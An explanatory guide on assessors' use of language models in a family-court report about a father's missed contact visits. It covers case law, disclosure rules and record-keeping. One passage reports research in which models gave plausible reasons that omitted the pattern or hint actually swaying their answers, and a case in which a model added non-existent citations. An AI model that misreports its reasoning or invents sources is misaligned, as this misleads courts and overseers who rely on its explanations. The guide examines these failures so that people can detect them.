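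> The centre offered Mr K ten visits and he missed five (attendance record and the centre's two cancellation emails). He missed four of the five visits that followed a night shift and one of the other five (employer's rota). Night shifts are the explanation that best fits these records, but this is a hypothesis. Ten visits is a small number, the shifts do not explain the fifth absence, and I do not know whether Mr K chose those shifts. I also considered avoidant attachment. The file records neglect in his childhood, but nobody has assessed his attachment style, and it would not explain why he mostly came when he had not worked the night before. His past depression and his dispute with a social worker may have played a part, but I cannot tell from the papers. I have not interviewed Mr K. His account of each missed date, and the date on which his employer fixed the rota, could change my view.

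The corrected version is more than twice as long and reaches a weaker conclusion. However, the judge can check every fact in it and see what would change the assessor's mind. If a barrister puts the attachment explanation to the assessor, she can point to the visits it doesn't fit.

Before signing, the assessor can put the draft away and explain the opinion aloud to a colleague who plays the opposing barrister. The assessor should take out any sentence she can't defend without going back to the model's wording.

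## Disclosing the model's part and answering for it in court

In a real hearing, a barrister can ask about the report as well as about Mr K. If a language model summarised his file or suggested an explanation, she may ask what the assessor typed, what the model produced and what the assessor changed. Courts have only recently begun to consider these questions, and most of the cases concern other kinds of evidence, such as financial calculations. The case closest to Mr K's is an English family case from September 2026.

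### The Copilot comments in the Cornwall reports

In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), a family court in Truro had to decide who should care for three children. A judgment in April had established that the parents had subjected two of them and an older sibling to extensive physical abuse. The mother had gone back to her own country, and the father wanted relatives there to bring the children up. An independent social worker, as an expert witness, assessed the parents and the relatives who might take the children. The Transparency Project points out that courts usually give such an expert's conclusions considerably more weight than those of the local authority's social workers.

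She submitted five assessments and did not mention AI in the first. In the second, in response to questions, she said she had made limited use of Microsoft Copilot, and not for her professional analysis. She said she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. But her later reports contained comments about their own wording. One described a passage as about half the length of an earlier version and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another praised the wording for keeping a balanced tone while highlighting how circumstances had changed.

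Chat tools often add a remark like this when they redraft a passage, describing what they changed. Anyone who copies the whole answer copies the remark too, and will normally notice it when rereading the report. The comments therefore suggested that she had not checked the final text and that Copilot had done more than correct her grammar.

According to So, the judge could not give the expert's evidence considerable weight because he concluded that AI had influenced a significant part of her report. This objection is to how she produced the report, and it would apply even if her conclusions were right.

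The judge saw "no significant issue" with using Copilot to transcribe conversations and help with grammar and spelling. He reasoned that Copilot was a closed, secure tool and that improving language and presentation was low-risk. This is only limited reassurance for assessors, because transcription and rewording can introduce errors. Halving a passage also means choosing what to leave out. A model that halved the corrected paragraph about Mr K might well produce one that reads better but omits the sentence "I have not interviewed Mr K".

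The judge also said that Practice Direction 25B, which requires experts to account for other people's part in their work, could extend to AI. On that reading, an expert in a family case may already have to disclose what a model did.

### Cases about other kinds of evidence

*M v F (Fact Finding Hearing)* (2026), a different case from the *M v F* about Cafcass's unpublished assessment tool, also concerned an account of what people did, but from an ordinary witness. *AI in the family courts*, by a family lawyer who writes as julia507, relays a report that the witness had used AI to help prepare a statement. Lawyers questioned the witness at length about how, but the judge still wasn't clear about the process. The judgment was unpublished when julia507 wrote, so these details are second-hand. If they are right, the witness's memory of using the tool was not enough to establish how the statement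 was produced.

The other two cases come from the United States and don't involve explanations of behaviour. *Matter of Weber* (2024) was a New York dispute over a family trust that owned property in the Bahamas. According to Whittaker's *Garbage in, garbage out*, the beneficiary, who argued that the trustee should have sold the property, hired an expert to calculate his losses. The expert had used Copilot to cross-check his figures. Mosby's *How not to use AI in expert evidence* (2024) reports that he couldn't recall his prompts, name the sources Copilot had relied on or explain how it reached its answers.

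The judge typed the same investment question into Copilot on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but he thought that any variation called the tool's reliability into question. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a hearing before deciding whether to admit it.

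In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota refused to consider a declaration from an expert on AI and misinformation. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist (Mosby, 2026, *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*). The expert believed that a language model had added them where he had left himself a note to add a citation. Mosby warns experts not to assume that they will spot errors in their own field. An assessor could likewise miss a made-up citation for a sentence such as "research links childhood neglect to missed contact", because she has probably read real papers that sound like the one cited.

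### Rules in force and rules still proposed

In Bond Solon's 2025 survey of expert witnesses, 89% thought they needed specific guidance on AI, according to the law firm briefing Kennedys' *AI*. They now have a good deal of it, but much of it isn't binding:

| Rule, guidance or proposal | Date | Status in December 2026 | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Direction 25B, as read in the Cornwall case | 2013; judgment 2026 | In force, but other judges may read it differently | Family courts, England and Wales |
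| Academy of Experts guidance | January 2026 | Professional guidance | Expert witnesses |
| Civil Justice Council's expert declaration | October 2026 | Proposal | Civil courts, England and Wales |
| Practice Note SC Gen 23 | February 2025 | In force | Supreme Court of New South Wales |
| Disclosure duty in *Weber* | October 2024 | Ruling by one county-level court | Persuasive elsewhere in New York |
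| Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | August 2025 | Proposal | US federal courts |

New South Wales has the strictest rule. An expert needs the Supreme Court's permission before using generative AI to draft any part of a report. The request must identify the tool and its intended use. If the court agrees, the report must disclose which parts relied on the tool, and the expert must keep records such as the prompts. The rule doesn't cover software that only corrects spelling or transcribes speech.

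Guidance from the Academy of Experts lists possible uses of AI, from self-education, such as asking a model to explain a technical concept, to AI-generated opinion. It can't bind a court, but the Cornwall judge discussed it at some length, so a barrister could reasonably ask whether an assessor had read it.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, proposes requiring disclosure of AI use rather than permission for it. Its working group made 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Ordinary witnesses would declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because courts want their evidence in their own words. Experts could use AI, but would have to declare any use that generated or influenced the substance of the report. They would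 have to give enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

The working group rejected several broader rules. For example, parties would not need permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (Civil Justice Council, 2026), the group had also proposed that transcription and spell checking need no declaration.

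Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' objection that nobody knows what counts as "influencing" evidence, since even routine preparation and research might qualify. The article is about witness statements, but experts would face the same difficulty. Suppose a model only compiled the chronology of Mr K's file, and left out his night shifts. The assessor might honestly declare that AI had not influenced her opinion, even though the omission had removed the main alternative to the attachment explanation. She would do better to disclose any AI-generated summary she relied on.

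Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, advised experts in November 2026 not to wait for the rule. According to So, she expects the declaration to cover the method, why AI was appropriate for it and, in exceptional cases, which tool the expert used. She also recommended that experts discuss any intended use of AI with the solicitor at the start, even if their instructions don't mention it. She was most worried about experts "outsourcing" their opinions.

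If the Civil Procedure Rule Committee adopts the proposal, it will apply only to civil cases. Family courts have their own rules and would need a separate change. Under the Children and Families Act 2014, neither a Cafcass officer nor a local authority's own social worker giving evidence in the authority's case counts as an expert, so Practice Direction 25B doesn't govern the social worker's assessment of Mr K. She still has to tell the court the truth, and her employer may have its own policy, but a parent's lawyer will often have to ask whether a model was involved.

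The proposed American Rule 707 would make little difference to a report like Mr K's. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the Rule 702 standards for expert testimony. If an assessor signs the report and testifies, Rule 702 already applies. The rules committee took comments until February 2026, and on the normal timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

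### What disclosure can and cannot show

Disclosing the prompts lets the other side test the model's explanation. Mr K's barrister may find that the assessor's first prompt began "I think it's his attachment style". He could then ask her why she suggested the answer, and an expert on his side could remove the suggestion and run the prompt again. Without the prompts, the barrister would have only the finished paragraph.

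He might also want to know why the model chose attachment. Disclosure can't settle that, even if the assessor asked the model for its reasons and kept the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and justified their choices with plausible arguments about the question that did not mention the pattern.

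Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. The figure may be different for newer models, but a reader can't tell from a single explanation whether it is complete. If the assessor's suggestion had swayed the model towards attachment, the model's written reasons might cite only Mr K's childhood and his row with the social worker.

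People also give reasons other than their real ones, as the experiment with switched choices showed. But a court can question an expert about her reasons, compare them with her notes and see whether she applies them consistently. An assessor giving evidence can't answer such questions for the model. In *Weber*, the judge asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it recommended that experts verify them. The advice was sensible, but it was also generated text, so it was very little evidence of how accurate the calculations were.

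Running the request again has limits too, because the second answer may differ by chance or because the supplier has updated the model. Twenty new runs would show how the current version tends to answer, but the old version may have answered quite differently.

Mosby advises experts to rely on a tool only if its results are fully replicable and they can explain how it generated them. Taken literally, this rules out using a language model for opinions, because nobody can trace in detail how a model arrived at a paragraph about a father's motives. The advice seems too strict for other tasks. If a model finds the two cancellation emails in a 400-page file, the assessor can open them, so it doesn't matter whether the model would find them again.

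Disclosure also depends on experts' honesty, and admitting to using a model invites questions that an expert might avoid by deleting the stray comments. Software and human readers can't reliably identify AI-written text, so courts will miss some undisclosed use. A judge might also discount a careful, fully disclosed report and accept a worse one that discloses nothing. That would be a reason to ask every expert the same questions about AI, whether or not the report mentions it.

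### Records to keep

An assessor who uses a model at any stage should save the following in the case file on the same day, because some services delete conversations and she won't remember the details months later:

- the tool's name and version, its settings and the date of each session
- every prompt in full, including any standing instructions or template from her employer
- a list of the documents she gave the model
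- every answer, including those she discarded
- each draft of the report, with the changes marked
- her own dated notes from before she first asked the model for an explanation
- what she checked against the original documents, and the errors she found
- any permission from her employer, solicitor or court

Assessors are more likely to throw away the model's unused answers than any other record. If an assessor asked the model five times and kept the answer she liked, the court needs to know about the other four. Her earlier notes matter because they are the best evidence that she had her own view before the model gave one.

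These records contain a family's private information, so she should protect them as carefully as the rest of the file. Courts differ on whether the other side can see them. American federal civil courts, for example, generally protect drafts of expert reports from disclosure, but it isn't clear whether a conversation with a model counts as a draft. She should keep the records either way, because she may need them to defend herself.

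The report itself needs only a short statement, but it has to be specific. "I used AI to assist with this report and take full responsibility for it" could describe a spelling check or a complete draft. For Mr K, the assessor might write:

> I gave the case file to a language model approved by my employer (name, version and dates). Its first draft counted seven missed visits and gave avoidant attachment as the cause. I checked the draft against the file and found that the centre had cancelled two of those visits and that most of the other absences followed night shifts. I corrected the count, compared the explanations and wrote the opinion section myself. The model also reworded the background section, and I checked each change. I have kept the prompts, answers and drafts.

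This statement shows the court that the assessor checked the first draft and what she changed as a result, though a nervous assessor might prefer not to admit that the draft was wrong.

### Questions about Mr K's report

A cross-examiner could put these questions to her:

| Question | What the assessor needs in order to answer |
|---|---|
| Did you have a view before you asked the model? | Her dated notes |
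| Did you tell it what you suspected? | The exact words of her first prompt |
| Did it have the rota and both cancellation emails? | The list of documents she supplied |
| How often did you ask why he missed the visits, and what were the other answers? | Every answer, with the number of times each cause came up |
| The first draft had the wrong count. What else was wrong? | Her record of checks |
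| Which sentences of your opinion did the model write? | The marked-up drafts |
| Would it give the same answer today? | An admission that it might not, and an opinion that doesn't depend on it |
| How did the model get from neglect to missed visits? | An admission that she doesn't know, and her own reasoning about the evidence |
| Leaving the model aside, why do you think the night shifts kept him away? | The attendance record, the rota and the limits of ten visits |
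| What did Mr K say when you asked him? | Her interview notes, or a plain statement that she hasn't interviewed him |

The first eight questions are about the model, and an assessor could answer them perfectly and still have no good evidence about Mr K. A barrister with little time should therefore start with the last two.

The local authority's barrister might instead suggest that the night-shift explanation came from the model as well. If it did, the assessor can say so and explain that she then compared the rota with the attendance record, date by date. Whether someone has tested an explanation matters more than where it came from, and anyone in the courtroom can repeat her comparison. She couldn't defend the attachment explanation this way, because the file contains no assessment of his attachment style.

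In the Cornwall case, the social worker first explained her use of Copilot in response to questions. Parties in English family cases normally have ten days after an expert's report arrives to send written questions. A lawyer who wants the prompts and discarded answers should ask for them then instead of waiting for the hearing, because the assessor is more likely to still have them.
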